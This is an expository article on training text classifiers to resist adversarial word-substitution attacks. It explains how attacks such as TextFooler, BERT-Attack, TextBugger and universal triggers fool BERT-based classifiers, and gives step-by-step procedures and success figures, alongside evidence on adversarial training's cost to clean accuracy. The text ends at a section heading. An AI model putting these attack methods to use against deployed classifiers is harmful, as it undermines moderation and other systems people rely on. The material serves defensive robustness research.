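# Filtering harmful adversarial examples when training robust text classifiers

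## Text classifiers, adversarial attacks and adversarial training

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Small changes in wording can make it choose the wrong label. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) altered a review from a standard collection that read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." They replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". To a human reader the review is still negative, but the neural network under attack changed its label from negative to positive.

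An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier err while the true label is meant to stay the same. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered inputs under their original labels. This makes the classifier harder to fool but can lower its accuracy on ordinary text, so several research groups try to filter out harmful altered inputs before the classifier learns from them. Here, "harmful" means damaging to the classifier's performance on its task, not offensive or dangerous.

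### Measures and datasets

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test reviews correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker skips the ten reviews that are already mislabeled and alters the other 90 to try to make the classifier mislabel them too. The attack succeeds on 60. The classifier still labels 30 of the original 100 reviews correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 30%. The attack success rate is 60 out of 90, or about 67%.

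Papers use different denominators for the attack success rate. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of defences against word substitution, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) divide successes by the number of texts attempted, as above. They measure clean accuracy on the whole test set but the attack figures on 1,000 randomly chosen texts, so the three numbers for a classifier may not be exactly consistent. Jin and colleagues divide wrong predictions by all adversarial examples. In one experiment they report a success rate of 99.7% and an accuracy under attack of 0.3%, which add up to 100%. This suggests that they count texts the classifier already misclassified before the attack as successes. The attacker in the example above would score 70% by that rule.

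Four English text datasets recur in this research. Jin and colleagues report the sizes of three, and Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) report the size of the fourth, SST-2, in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*.

- SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has 67,349 training sentences and 872 development sentences, with 17 words on average. Its test labels are not public, so researchers usually report results on the development sentences.
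- IMDB has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, labelled positive or negative, and a typical review runs to more than 200 words.
- MR has about 9,000 training and 1,000 test items, also positive or negative film reviews, but only some 20 words long.
- AG News has 120,000 training and 7,600 test items of about 43 words, sorted into world, sports, business, and science and technology.

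### How a word-substitution attack works

The attacker starts from a text $x$ with correct label $y$ and looks for a text $x'$ that the classifier gives a label other than $y$ and whose similarity to $x$ stays above some threshold. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software toolkit for running such attacks, divides any attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of transforming the text and a search method. TextFooler, an attack introduced by Jin and colleagues, needs only the labels and confidence scores that the classifier returns for the texts the attacker submits.

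1. The attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls. If a deletion flips the label by itself, the rise in the new label's score counts too. Words with the largest totals come first in the queue, and function words such as "the" drop out.
2. For the first word in the queue, the attacker collects up to 50 candidate synonyms. These are its nearest neighbours among word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, here built so that synonyms lie close together.
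3. Candidates with a different part of speech drop out. So do those that change the sentence too much, as judged by a second model that turns whole sentences into vectors and compares them.
4. The attacker submits the sentence once with each surviving candidate.
5. If any candidate flips the label, the attacker keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise the candidate that most reduces confidence in the correct label goes into the sentence, and the attacker moves on to the next word.

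The main target was BERT, a language model that developers adapt to a particular task by further training. On MR, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about 17% of the words and querying the model an average of 166 times per review. Much of this drop depended on the ranking in the first step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

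TextFooler's synonym list ignores context, so *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes candidate replacements from BERT, which predicts plausible words for a position from the surrounding sentence. The attack ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, then feeds BERT the unmasked sentence so that the original word still guides the predictions. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms (both "good" and "bad" fit after "the film was"), so for sentiment tasks the attack also removes antonyms with a dictionary. BERT-ATTACK reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB to 11.4% using 454 queries per review, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% using 1,134.

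*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tries five edits on each important word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a lookalike ("fo0lish"), or replacing the whole word with a near neighbour. It keeps the edit that most lowers confidence in the correct label. Misspellings work because many classifiers have a fixed vocabulary and map every unfamiliar string to a single "unknown" vector, which loses the word's meaning even though a human can still read it. When the attacker can see only the classifier's outputs, TextBugger ranks the sentences of a document by importance, then ranks the words inside the important ones. An attacker with full access can rank words by the classifier's gradients instead.

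The damage these attacks do depends heavily on the limits the experimenter sets. Li, Xu and colleagues set four: a minimum sentence similarity of 0.84, at most 50 synonyms per word, a maximum share of changed words (30% on AG News, 10% on the longer IMDB reviews), and a maximum number of queries equal to 50 times the length of the text. Without such limits, some attacks will change every word in a sentence if necessary. Two later studies ran TextFooler against an undefended BERT classifier on the SST-2 development set. Zhu, Gu and colleagues capped the changed words at 15%, set limits on similarity and synonyms like those above, and found an accuracy under attack of 32.8%. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *PlugAT*, kept the toolkit's default settings and found 4.9%. The classifiers may differ a little in training, but most of that gap presumably comes from the attack settings, so comparing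 accuracy under attack across papers is of little use unless the settings match.

### Adversarial training on word vectors

Most adversarial training for text does not touch the words. A neural classifier first converts a text into a table of word vectors $X$, with one row per word or word fragment, and the training procedure adds a small table of numbers $\delta$ to it. This is embedding-space adversarial training ("embedding" is another name for a word vector). Its objective has two levels:

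$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The loss $L$ grows as the output of the classifier $f_\theta$ moves away from the correct label $y$. For each training text, the inner maximisation holds the classifier fixed and searches for the perturbation $\delta$, of size $\epsilon$ or less, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average over the training data $D$. Training alternates between the two, so the perturbations keep adapting to the current classifier.

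For a large network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD (a slightly odd name here, since the perturbation climbs the loss). One ascent step is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right)$$

where $g(\delta_t)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. The gradient gives, for every number in the table, the direction and rate at which a change would raise the loss. Dividing it by its own length $\|g\|_F$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) leaves only the direction, and the step size $\alpha$ then fixes how far the perturbation moves. The projection $\Pi$ is a leash: if the new perturbation is longer than $\epsilon$, it shrinks back to length $\epsilon$. After $K$ such steps, the classifier trains on $X+\delta_K$ with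 the original label.

Zheng and colleagues take two steps of size 0.03 from a small random starting point, with a bound of 0.1. If a perturbation started at zero and kept moving in one direction, the projection would first act at the fourth step, when it would cut the length from 0.12 to 0.1. Using few steps is common because each one needs a full forward and backward pass through the network.

When PGD computes the gradient for the perturbation, it can also get the gradient for the classifier's parameters with almost no extra computation, but plain PGD discards the parameter gradient at every step except the last. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) instead averages the parameter gradients over all $K$ steps and then makes a single update. In effect, the classifier trains on $K$ versions of each text, from the random starting perturbation to nearly the strongest one. Zhu, Cheng and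 colleagues designed the method to improve performance on ordinary text, not security. On SST-2, they used a perturbation bound of 0.6 and two steps of size 0.1. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses FreeLB as a baseline, with three steps.

Li, Xu and colleagues built FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB, for defence. They reasoned that a classifier that has seen only tiny perturbations will fail against a strong attack, so they removed the projection and raised the number of steps to 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Without the projection, a perturbation can move at most $t\alpha$ from its starting point after $t$ steps of size $\alpha$.

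In the original FreeLB paper, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues call an attacker who works on word vectors strictly stronger than one who works on text, since vectors can move in ways that no word swap can produce. This is true only if the permitted region also contains the word swaps, which it may not when $\epsilon$ is small.

### Training on rewritten text

In adversarial data augmentation, the developer runs an attack such as TextFooler on the training set, adds the rewritten sentences that fool the classifier to the training data under their original labels, and retrains the classifier. Jin and colleagues did this for BERT on MR. Accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the share of words the attacker had to change rose from 16.7% to 21.0%.

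The rewritten examples are real sentences, so a person or a program can read and check them, whereas a perturbed table of vectors generally doesn't correspond to any sentence. But augmentation covers very few of the possible variants. A 20-word review with 50 possible replacements for each word has more than $10^{34}$ variants, and the developer adds perhaps one of them. The developer also has to choose an attack in advance. Zhu, Gu and colleagues even claim that augmentation works only against the attack that generated the examples, though the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues directly compares the methods under more than one attack. The figures show the percentage of 1,000 test texts that BERT classifiers label correctly under attack.

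| Training method | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

Augmentation does better than FreeLB against TextFooler on the short news items but clearly worse on the long reviews, as one would expect if the number of possible rewrites is what limits augmentation. FreeLB++ is well ahead in three of the four columns. In the fourth, BERT-Attack on AG News, it does slightly worse than FreeLB, so larger perturbations do not help against every attack.

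### The assumption behind both methods

Both kinds of adversarial training keep the original label. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, who perturb word vectors, explicitly assume that a small perturbation does not change the correct label. They chose vectors partly because they saw no reliable way to swap words and preserve the label without human checks. FreeLB++ relaxes the limit on the size of the perturbation.

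People can judge whether rewritten text keeps its original label. Jin and colleagues had human judges label a shuffled mix of original and adversarial sentences, with 100 adversarial examples from MR, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. Some of the other 8% may be ordinary disagreement between judges. Still, it is not obviously a good idea to train on added examples when up to one in twelve has the wrong label, and TextFooler is among the more careful attacks. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) evaluated several attack methods with automatic measures and human judges, and found that most of them fool the classifier but often produce unnatural language and fail to preserve the original label.

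A correct label does not guarantee that an adversarial example is useful for training. Zheng and colleagues observe that training on some adversarial examples makes the classifier worse on the clean texts they came from. The min-max objective does not prevent this, because its inner maximization selects perturbations that raise the loss, and destroying the meaning of a sentence is a very effective way to raise it. Augmentation has the same problem because it adds rewrites to the training set when they fool the classifier. In both cases the classifier is then trained to predict the original label, on the assumption that every perturbed example is worth learning from.

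## How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs

Adversarial training lowered a classifier's clean accuracy by nearly six percentage points in one published experiment and raised it by one point in another. The effect depends on the method, how strongly the developer applies it, and the dataset.

### Older defences compared in 2022

Three groups proposed new defences for BERT in 2022 and compared them with older ones. *Towards Adversarially Robust Text Classifiers by Learning to Reweight Clean Examples* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested augmentation, FreeLB and FreeLB++ on three datasets. Zhu, Gu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on SST-2 and IMDB. The results for the older defences are more useful here, because researchers have little reason to make a competitor look good. But they may tune a competitor less carefully, which would exaggerate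 how much clean accuracy it loses.

The table includes four methods not yet described. TAVAT resembles PGD but limits the perturbation separately for each word or word fragment. InfoBERT adds two terms from information theory to the training loss. ASCC and DNE let a word's vector move anywhere inside the region spanned by the vectors of the word and its synonyms (their "convex hull"). The first column of figures gives clean accuracy after ordinary training, in per cent. The other columns give the change in percentage points, and a dash means that the group did not report the method.

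| Study and dataset | Ordinary | Augmentation | FreeLB | FreeLB++ (10 steps) | PGD | TAVAT | InfoBERT | ASCC | DNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, SST-2 | 93.2 | −3.7 | +0.7 | −0.3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Xu and colleagues, MR | 87.2 | −2.1 | +0.8 | +1.1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Xu and colleagues, AG News | 94.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.8 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zhu, Gu and colleagues, SST-2 | 92.4 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.9 | – | −0.2 | −0.2 | −5.2 | −5.8 |
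| Zhu, Gu and colleagues, IMDB | 91.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.9 | – | +0.3 | +0.7 | −4.8 | −5.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues, SST-2 | 92.5 | – | +0.6 | – | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, IMDB | 94.2 | – | +0.5 | – | +0.4 | +0.1 | +1.0 | – | – |

FreeLB raises both clean accuracy and accuracy under a TextFooler attack in all seven rows, though on MR accuracy under attack rises only from 8.3% to 8.4%. PGD also raises both in its two rows, and on IMDB it lifts accuracy under TextFooler from 12.2% to 34.5%. So a classifier does not always have to give up clean accuracy to become harder to fool.

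The two convex-hull methods, ASCC and DNE, lose about five points of clean accuracy on every dataset without making the classifier more robust. On SST-2, the undefended classifier keeps 32.8% accuracy under TextFooler, the ASCC classifier 32.0% and the DNE classifier 26.5%. On IMDB, both do much worse under attack than the undefended classifier. Zhu, Gu and colleagues took the settings from the original papers, and these may not suit their set-up, since a defence should not make a classifier easier to fool. I would not treat these results as showing how much clean accuracy a robust classifier normally loses.

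On SST-2, most of the smaller changes in accuracy mean little individually. A difference of 0.4 points on 872 development sentences is three or four sentences, and the sampling error for a classifier with 92% accuracy is about 0.9 points. IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, so the same difference is 100 reviews and the sampling error is below 0.2 points. Retraining from a different random start can also change the result. Of the three groups, only Xu and colleagues report repeating their experiments, running each one three times.

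Comparisons are also valid only within a row. The clean accuracy of the undefended classifier on IMDB differs by three points between Zhu, Gu and colleagues' paper and Zheng and colleagues' paper, which is more than any gain in the table. One likely reason is that Zhu, Gu and colleagues truncated every text to a length of 200, which shortens many IMDB reviews.

### Why augmentation cost 3.7 points in one study and 0.2 in another

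On SST-2, augmentation lowered clean accuracy from 93.2% to 89.5% in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but only from 92.4% to 92.2% in those of Zhu, Gu and colleagues. On 872 sentences, these drops amount to about 32 and two extra mistakes, respectively.

The gap matters in practice. Suppose attackers alter a share $q$ of the texts that reach a classifier. If training lowers clean accuracy by $c$ points and raises accuracy under attack by $a$ points, it reduces the total number of mistakes only when

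$$q > \frac{c}{c+a}$$

For Xu and colleagues, augmentation raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.6% to 17.8%, so $a$ is 12.2 and the threshold is 23% of all texts. For Zhu, Gu and colleagues it rose from 32.8% to 46.7%, and the threshold is 1.4%. It is hard to imagine an ordinary review site where attackers write almost a quarter of the text. (The calculation assumes that every attacker uses TextFooler with the settings of the study, and that all mistakes are equally bad.)

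The most likely explanation is the strength of the attack that produced the training examples. Zhu, Gu and colleagues capped changed words at 15% in their tests, which allows two or three changes in a typical SST-2 sentence. They do not state whether the cap also applied to the rewrites they trained on, but it would be natural to use it for both. Xu and colleagues report no limits, but their undefended classifier did almost as badly under TextFooler as the one that Zheng and colleagues attacked with default settings, so they probably used loose limits too. A looser attack replaces more words, so more of the resulting sentences no longer match their labels.

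A looser attack also produces more training data. Neither group reports how many rewrites it added, but TextFooler succeeded on 94.0% of the attempted texts for Xu and colleagues and on 64.1% for Zhu, Gu and colleagues. If each group attacked every training sentence once and kept the successes, and if the success rates were similar on the training set, Xu and colleagues added about 47% more rewrites than Zhu, Gu and colleagues.

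Differences in training explain less. Both groups trained for ten epochs (full passes through the training data) with the same learning rate, and the batch sizes were 32 and 64. Xu and colleagues set aside a tenth of each training set for validation, but they did so before comparing methods, so it should affect ordinary training as well. They do describe a harsher form of augmentation, which picks the synonym that raises the loss most, and say it makes classifiers more robust than the version in the earlier benchmark of word-substitution defences. That fits the idea that they used stronger adversarial training, but nobody has swapped the two versions while holding everything else fixed, so this remains an inference.

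The choice of attack mattered in one study, in which Xu and colleagues augmented MR with rewrites from three attacks, one at a time, and then tested each retrained classifier against the attack that had produced its rewrites.

| Source of the added rewrites | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the same attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | – |
| TextBugger | 87.0 | 29.9 → 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 85.1 | 8.3 → 14.3 |
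| BERT-Attack | 84.0 | 9.9 → 24.1 |

Training on TextBugger's rewrites barely reduced clean accuracy, but it also failed to protect the classifier against TextBugger. Training on BERT-Attack's rewrites reduced clean accuracy the most and gave the largest improvement in robustness. Three attacks on one small dataset are too little evidence for a general rule, but a small loss of clean accuracy may mean that the classifier learned very little from the training examples. A report of "no loss of clean accuracy" is therefore of little use unless it also gives the accuracy under attack.

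### What happens as the dose increases

Zhu, Gu and colleagues trained classifiers with 10, 30 and 50 ascent steps of FreeLB++, which has no projection to hold the perturbation back.

| Ascent steps | SST-2, clean | SST-2, under TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.4 | 32.8 | 91.2 | 30.7 |
| 10 | 93.3 | 41.9 | 92.1 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 93.4 | 45.6 | 92.3 | 49.8 |
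| 50 | 92.0 | 45.5 | 92.3 | 50.2 |

Increasing FreeLB++ from 30 to 50 steps on SST-2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points without improving robustness against TextFooler. Zhu, Gu and colleagues conclude that too many steps hurt accuracy, and their own method shows a similar decline. But the FreeLB++ results only weakly support that conclusion, because the drop represents about twelve sentences, it leaves accuracy only 0.4 points below ordinary training, and no comparable drop occurs on IMDB. The extra 20 steps add almost no robustness against TextFooler on IMDB either.

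Developers can also intensify adversarial training by combining two kinds of it, but the effect on clean accuracy is hard to predict from each kind alone. On SST-2, FreeLB++ with 30 steps raised clean accuracy from 92.4% to 93.4% when used alone. When Zhu, Gu and colleagues applied the same procedure to a training set that already contained adversarial rewrites, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.9%. Even a single ascent step on the augmented data lowered it to 91.3%. Adding the separate effects of FreeLB++ and augmentation would have predicted a gain of 0.8 points over the 92.4% baseline, but the combination with 30 steps led to a loss of 1.5. It did make the model somewhat more robust, with 51.5% accuracy under TextBugger, compared with 47.4% for FreeLB++ alone and 42.0% for augmentation alone.

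The proportion of perturbed text also matters, but two results look contradictory. Zhu, Gu and colleagues trained a classifier only on adversarial rewrites of SST-2, and its clean accuracy was about 15%. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) also trained only on perturbed text but reported a gain.

Arockiaraj and colleagues trained a classifier against universal triggers, which are short phrases that flip the classifier's label when placed before almost any input. A trigger such as "wondrously radiant vitality" makes a sentiment classifier label negative reviews as positive. They generated triggers against the current classifier, added them to the start of training reviews, retrained the classifier, and repeated this 100 times.

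| Training data during the 100 rounds | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 82.5 | 3.0 |
| Original reviews, plus copies of 60% with triggers | 78.7 | 32.9 |
| Original reviews, plus copies of 100% with triggers | 78.0 | 32.9 |
| Only reviews with triggers | 83.9 | 48.8 |

A trigger leaves every word of the original review in place, so the classifier can still learn from the review, whereas a word-substitution attack targets the words that indicate the label. This difference probably explains much of the contrast with the 15% result.

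The gain itself is doubtful. Arockiaraj and colleagues measure accuracy only on reviews with the label they are trying to flip, here negative. Judging by the reported fractions, there are 428 of these, so the gain on clean text is six reviews. A classifier that labelled every review negative would score 100% in both columns. Training against triggers that push towards "positive" could well make a classifier lean towards "negative", which would count as an improvement on this measure. In the shorter experiments, with 20 rounds, accuracy without a trigger showed no clear pattern. It was 82.0% after training with triggers on 40% of the reviews, 82.9% with 60%, 84.1% with 80% and 78.7% with 100%. The paper dates from May 2026 but builds on code from 2019 and cites nothing later than 2021, so it is not evidence about recent models.

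Clean accuracy, even when measured properly, can hide a shift from one kind of error to the other. Suppose a moderation filter reads 10,000 messages, of which 100 are abusive, and labels all of them correctly. If adversarial training then makes it flag 100 innocent messages as abusive, its clean accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but half of its flags are now false. For a filter like this, the false-alarm rate on ordinary text is a better measure of the harm from adversarial training than clean accuracy is.

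### Differences between datasets

Xu and colleagues found that augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points on SST-2 and 2.1 on MR but raised it by 0.3 on AG News, with the same attack and type of classifier. Accuracy under TextFooler also rose most on AG News, from 19.6% to 41.1%. Training set size cannot fully explain these differences, because SST-2 has more than seven times as many training texts as MR and still lost more clean accuracy.

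An older experiment produced a similar split, with clean accuracy falling gradually during adversarial training on IMDB but not on AG News. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked two kinds of small neural network that predate BERT. Their attack finds the nearest point on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, and picks the synonym that moves the text furthest in that direction. They started adversarial training from already trained classifiers. In every epoch, they attacked the training texts that the current classifier labelled correctly and added the successful rewrites to the training set.

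Clean accuracy suffered on IMDB and held up on AG News, even though human judgements suggest that the AG News rewrites had more wrong labels. Meng and Wattenhofer had five workers label each of 100 original and 100 adversarial texts from each dataset and took the majority answer. The workers were right about 92% of the originals and 90% of the rewrites on IMDB, but their accuracy fell from 90% to 81% on AG News. Wrong labels are therefore probably not the only thing that makes adversarial examples harmful.

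IMDB doesn't always lose more clean accuracy, either. Zhu, Gu and colleagues found that augmentation slightly raised clean accuracy on IMDB. They used BERT and prepared a fixed set of rewrites, whereas Meng and Wattenhofer used much smaller networks and made new rewrites in every epoch. InfoBERT reversed the 2020 pattern, as both groups that tested it found a small loss on SST-2 and a gain on IMDB.

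The measured drop in clean accuracy also depends on which clean text the researcher uses. Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers on one of two film-review datasets and tested them on the other.

| Training method | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDB | Trained on IMDB, tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 86.7 |
| FreeLB | 89.2 | 87.8 |
| PGD | 89.9 | 88.5 |

The methods trained on SST-2 gained 0.6 and 0.4 points of clean accuracy on SST-2. On IMDB reviews they lost 1.6 and 0.9 points, well outside the sampling error. When the training and test datasets were swapped, both methods gained accuracy on the unfamiliar text. Users rarely write text that looks exactly like the training set, so a developer who checks clean accuracy only on the matching test set could miss a loss or underestimate a gain.

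### Results for newer models

The most careful recent measurement is in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026). It covers models that are closely related to classifiers but give a text a score instead of a label. The paper's retriever finds passages that match a search query, its reranker orders a shortlist of passages by reading each one together with the query, and its reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones. The retriever builds on BERT, and the other two build on newer language models with 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters.

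The table shows average performance on unperturbed benchmarks. For the retriever and reranker, this measures how well the top ten search results are ordered. For the reward model, it is the percentage of cases where the model scores the better answer higher.

| Training method | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.0 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| PGD, one step | 58.1 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
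| Simple character and word edits | 57.4 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Word-fragment swaps chosen by gradient | 56.8 | 61.5 | 63.2 |
| Inserted sentences or queries | 57.0 | 61.9 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 57.3 | 62.3 | 62.7 |
| All of the above except paraphrases | 57.7 | 62.4 | 62.9 |

Of the 18 adversarially trained models, ten did better on clean data than their ordinarily trained counterparts, three did equally well and five did worse. Four of those five were reward models, and the largest loss was 0.6 points. Robustness also improved but remained modest. With up to 512 rounds of character and word edits, an attacker could move 99.7% of irrelevant passages to first place in the ranking with the ordinarily trained retriever, and 93.5% with the one that had the combined training. The average number of rounds needed rose from 63 to 163.

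These results come from favourable settings, because Tamber and colleagues tried several training strengths and reported the one with the lowest loss on clean development data. The benchmarks in the table are separate from that data, which makes the gains credible. The experiment shows that there is often a setting with little loss of clean accuracy, but a developer who needs more robustness may need stronger training. At high strength, the combined reward model had a higher loss on clean data than with ordinary training. Tamber and colleagues also note that earlier work on chatbots, from 2024 and 2025, often found that adversarial training made the models less useful.

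For character edits, word-fragment swaps and inserted sentences, their training objective penalises the model only if the altered text scores higher than the original. A passage that the edits have garbled can therefore score lower without penalty. Augmentation makes no such allowance, however badly a rewrite has damaged the text, and this difference may matter more than the settings.

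## Why training on adversarial text can lower clean accuracy

Filtering helps only if the loss of clean accuracy comes from particular harmful training examples. Some of the loss may instead come from robustness itself, because a robust classifier can't rely on every clue that works on ordinary text. A filter can recover that part of the loss only by making the classifier less robust.

### When robustness has to cost accuracy

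*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

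With 100 weak features and $\eta = 0.3$, the sign of any one feature matches the label only 62% of the time. But their average has mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 0.1, so its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean. A classifier that uses the average and ignores the strong feature is right about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.6 can move the mean of the average to $-0.3y$, which makes the same classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attacker.

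A cleverer combination of the features doesn't escape the problem. On clean inputs, the strong feature and the average disagree about 5% of the time, and the average is then almost always right. On attacked inputs they disagree about 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot tell which situation it is in. Each point of clean accuracy that it gives up by siding with the strong feature therefore buys 19 points of accuracy under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general version, in which $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature (here 0.95):

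$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

In text, for example, suppose people who liked a film tend to write "film" and people who disliked it tend to write "movie". A classifier could combine hundreds of such habits to classify reviews accurately, but an attacker can swap the words without changing the meaning. Adversarial training on these rewrites teaches the classifier to ignore the difference, so its clean accuracy falls. Checking the rewrites for wrong labels or bad English would not help, because they have neither.

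The labels in the mathematical example are debatable, though. An attacked input keeps its original label only because the label depends on where the input came from. Someone who knew all the probabilities and saw only a typical attacked input would put the odds at about 3.5 million to one in favor of the opposite label. With text, a reader can judge the rewritten version directly and may decide that the original label no longer fits.

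Tsipras and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training with their largest pixel-by-pixel perturbation lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. Replacing half of each training batch with clean images raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.9% to 37.6%. A filter that only reduces the number of adversarial examples could produce a similar tradeoff, so a gain in clean accuracy alone is weak evidence that the filter has identified the harmful ones.

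The amount of training data also mattered. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, but it lowered accuracy as the training set grew. Results on text do not fit this pattern neatly. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, FreeLB++ raised clean accuracy on AG News, the largest of the three training sets, and slightly lowered it on SST-2.

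### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of a classifier under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to push them across. In the opening example of 100 reviews, the natural error is 10% and the boundary error 60%, which makes a robust error of 70%. (A real attack may miss some successful perturbations, so it gives only a lower limit for the boundary error.)

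Reducing either natural error or boundary error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the correct label alternates between narrow strips, each as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can change its answer on every input. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so it does better under attack even though it is useless.

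Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(X),f_\theta(X+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on clean inputs. The second penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions, and $1/\lambda$ sets its weight. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised accuracy under attack by only 6.0. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, raising the weight across the whole range lowered clean accuracy by 0.25 points.

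### The evidence from images that both goals are possible

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the trade-off is not inherent in real image data. For each training image in four datasets, they found the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair was 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while attackers in standard experiments may change each value by at most 0.031. The distance was smallest relative to the allowed change on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the closest pair was 0.094 apart after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

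This separation guarantees that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose any two inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input by less than $r$, it remains less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the prediction stays correct. This argument does not apply to the example by Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap and its attacker can move each weak feature by the full distance between the two class means.

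Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods, which generalise badly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 99.8% of the clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% after ordinary training. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN it raised clean accuracy after adversarial training from 91.7% to 93.1%, and accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10 it raised clean accuracy to 85.2% but slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

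The guarantee also requires knowing the full extent of every class, but a real classifier is trained only on samples. The "No Free Robustness" theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) covers a family of problems in which a fully robust classifier always exists and an ordinary learner reaches 100% test accuracy, yet a learner may be unable to find the robust classifier from the data. So the separation of image classes rules out one reason for a loss of clean accuracy, but it doesn't show that better training would remove the loss.

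### One word can change the label of a text

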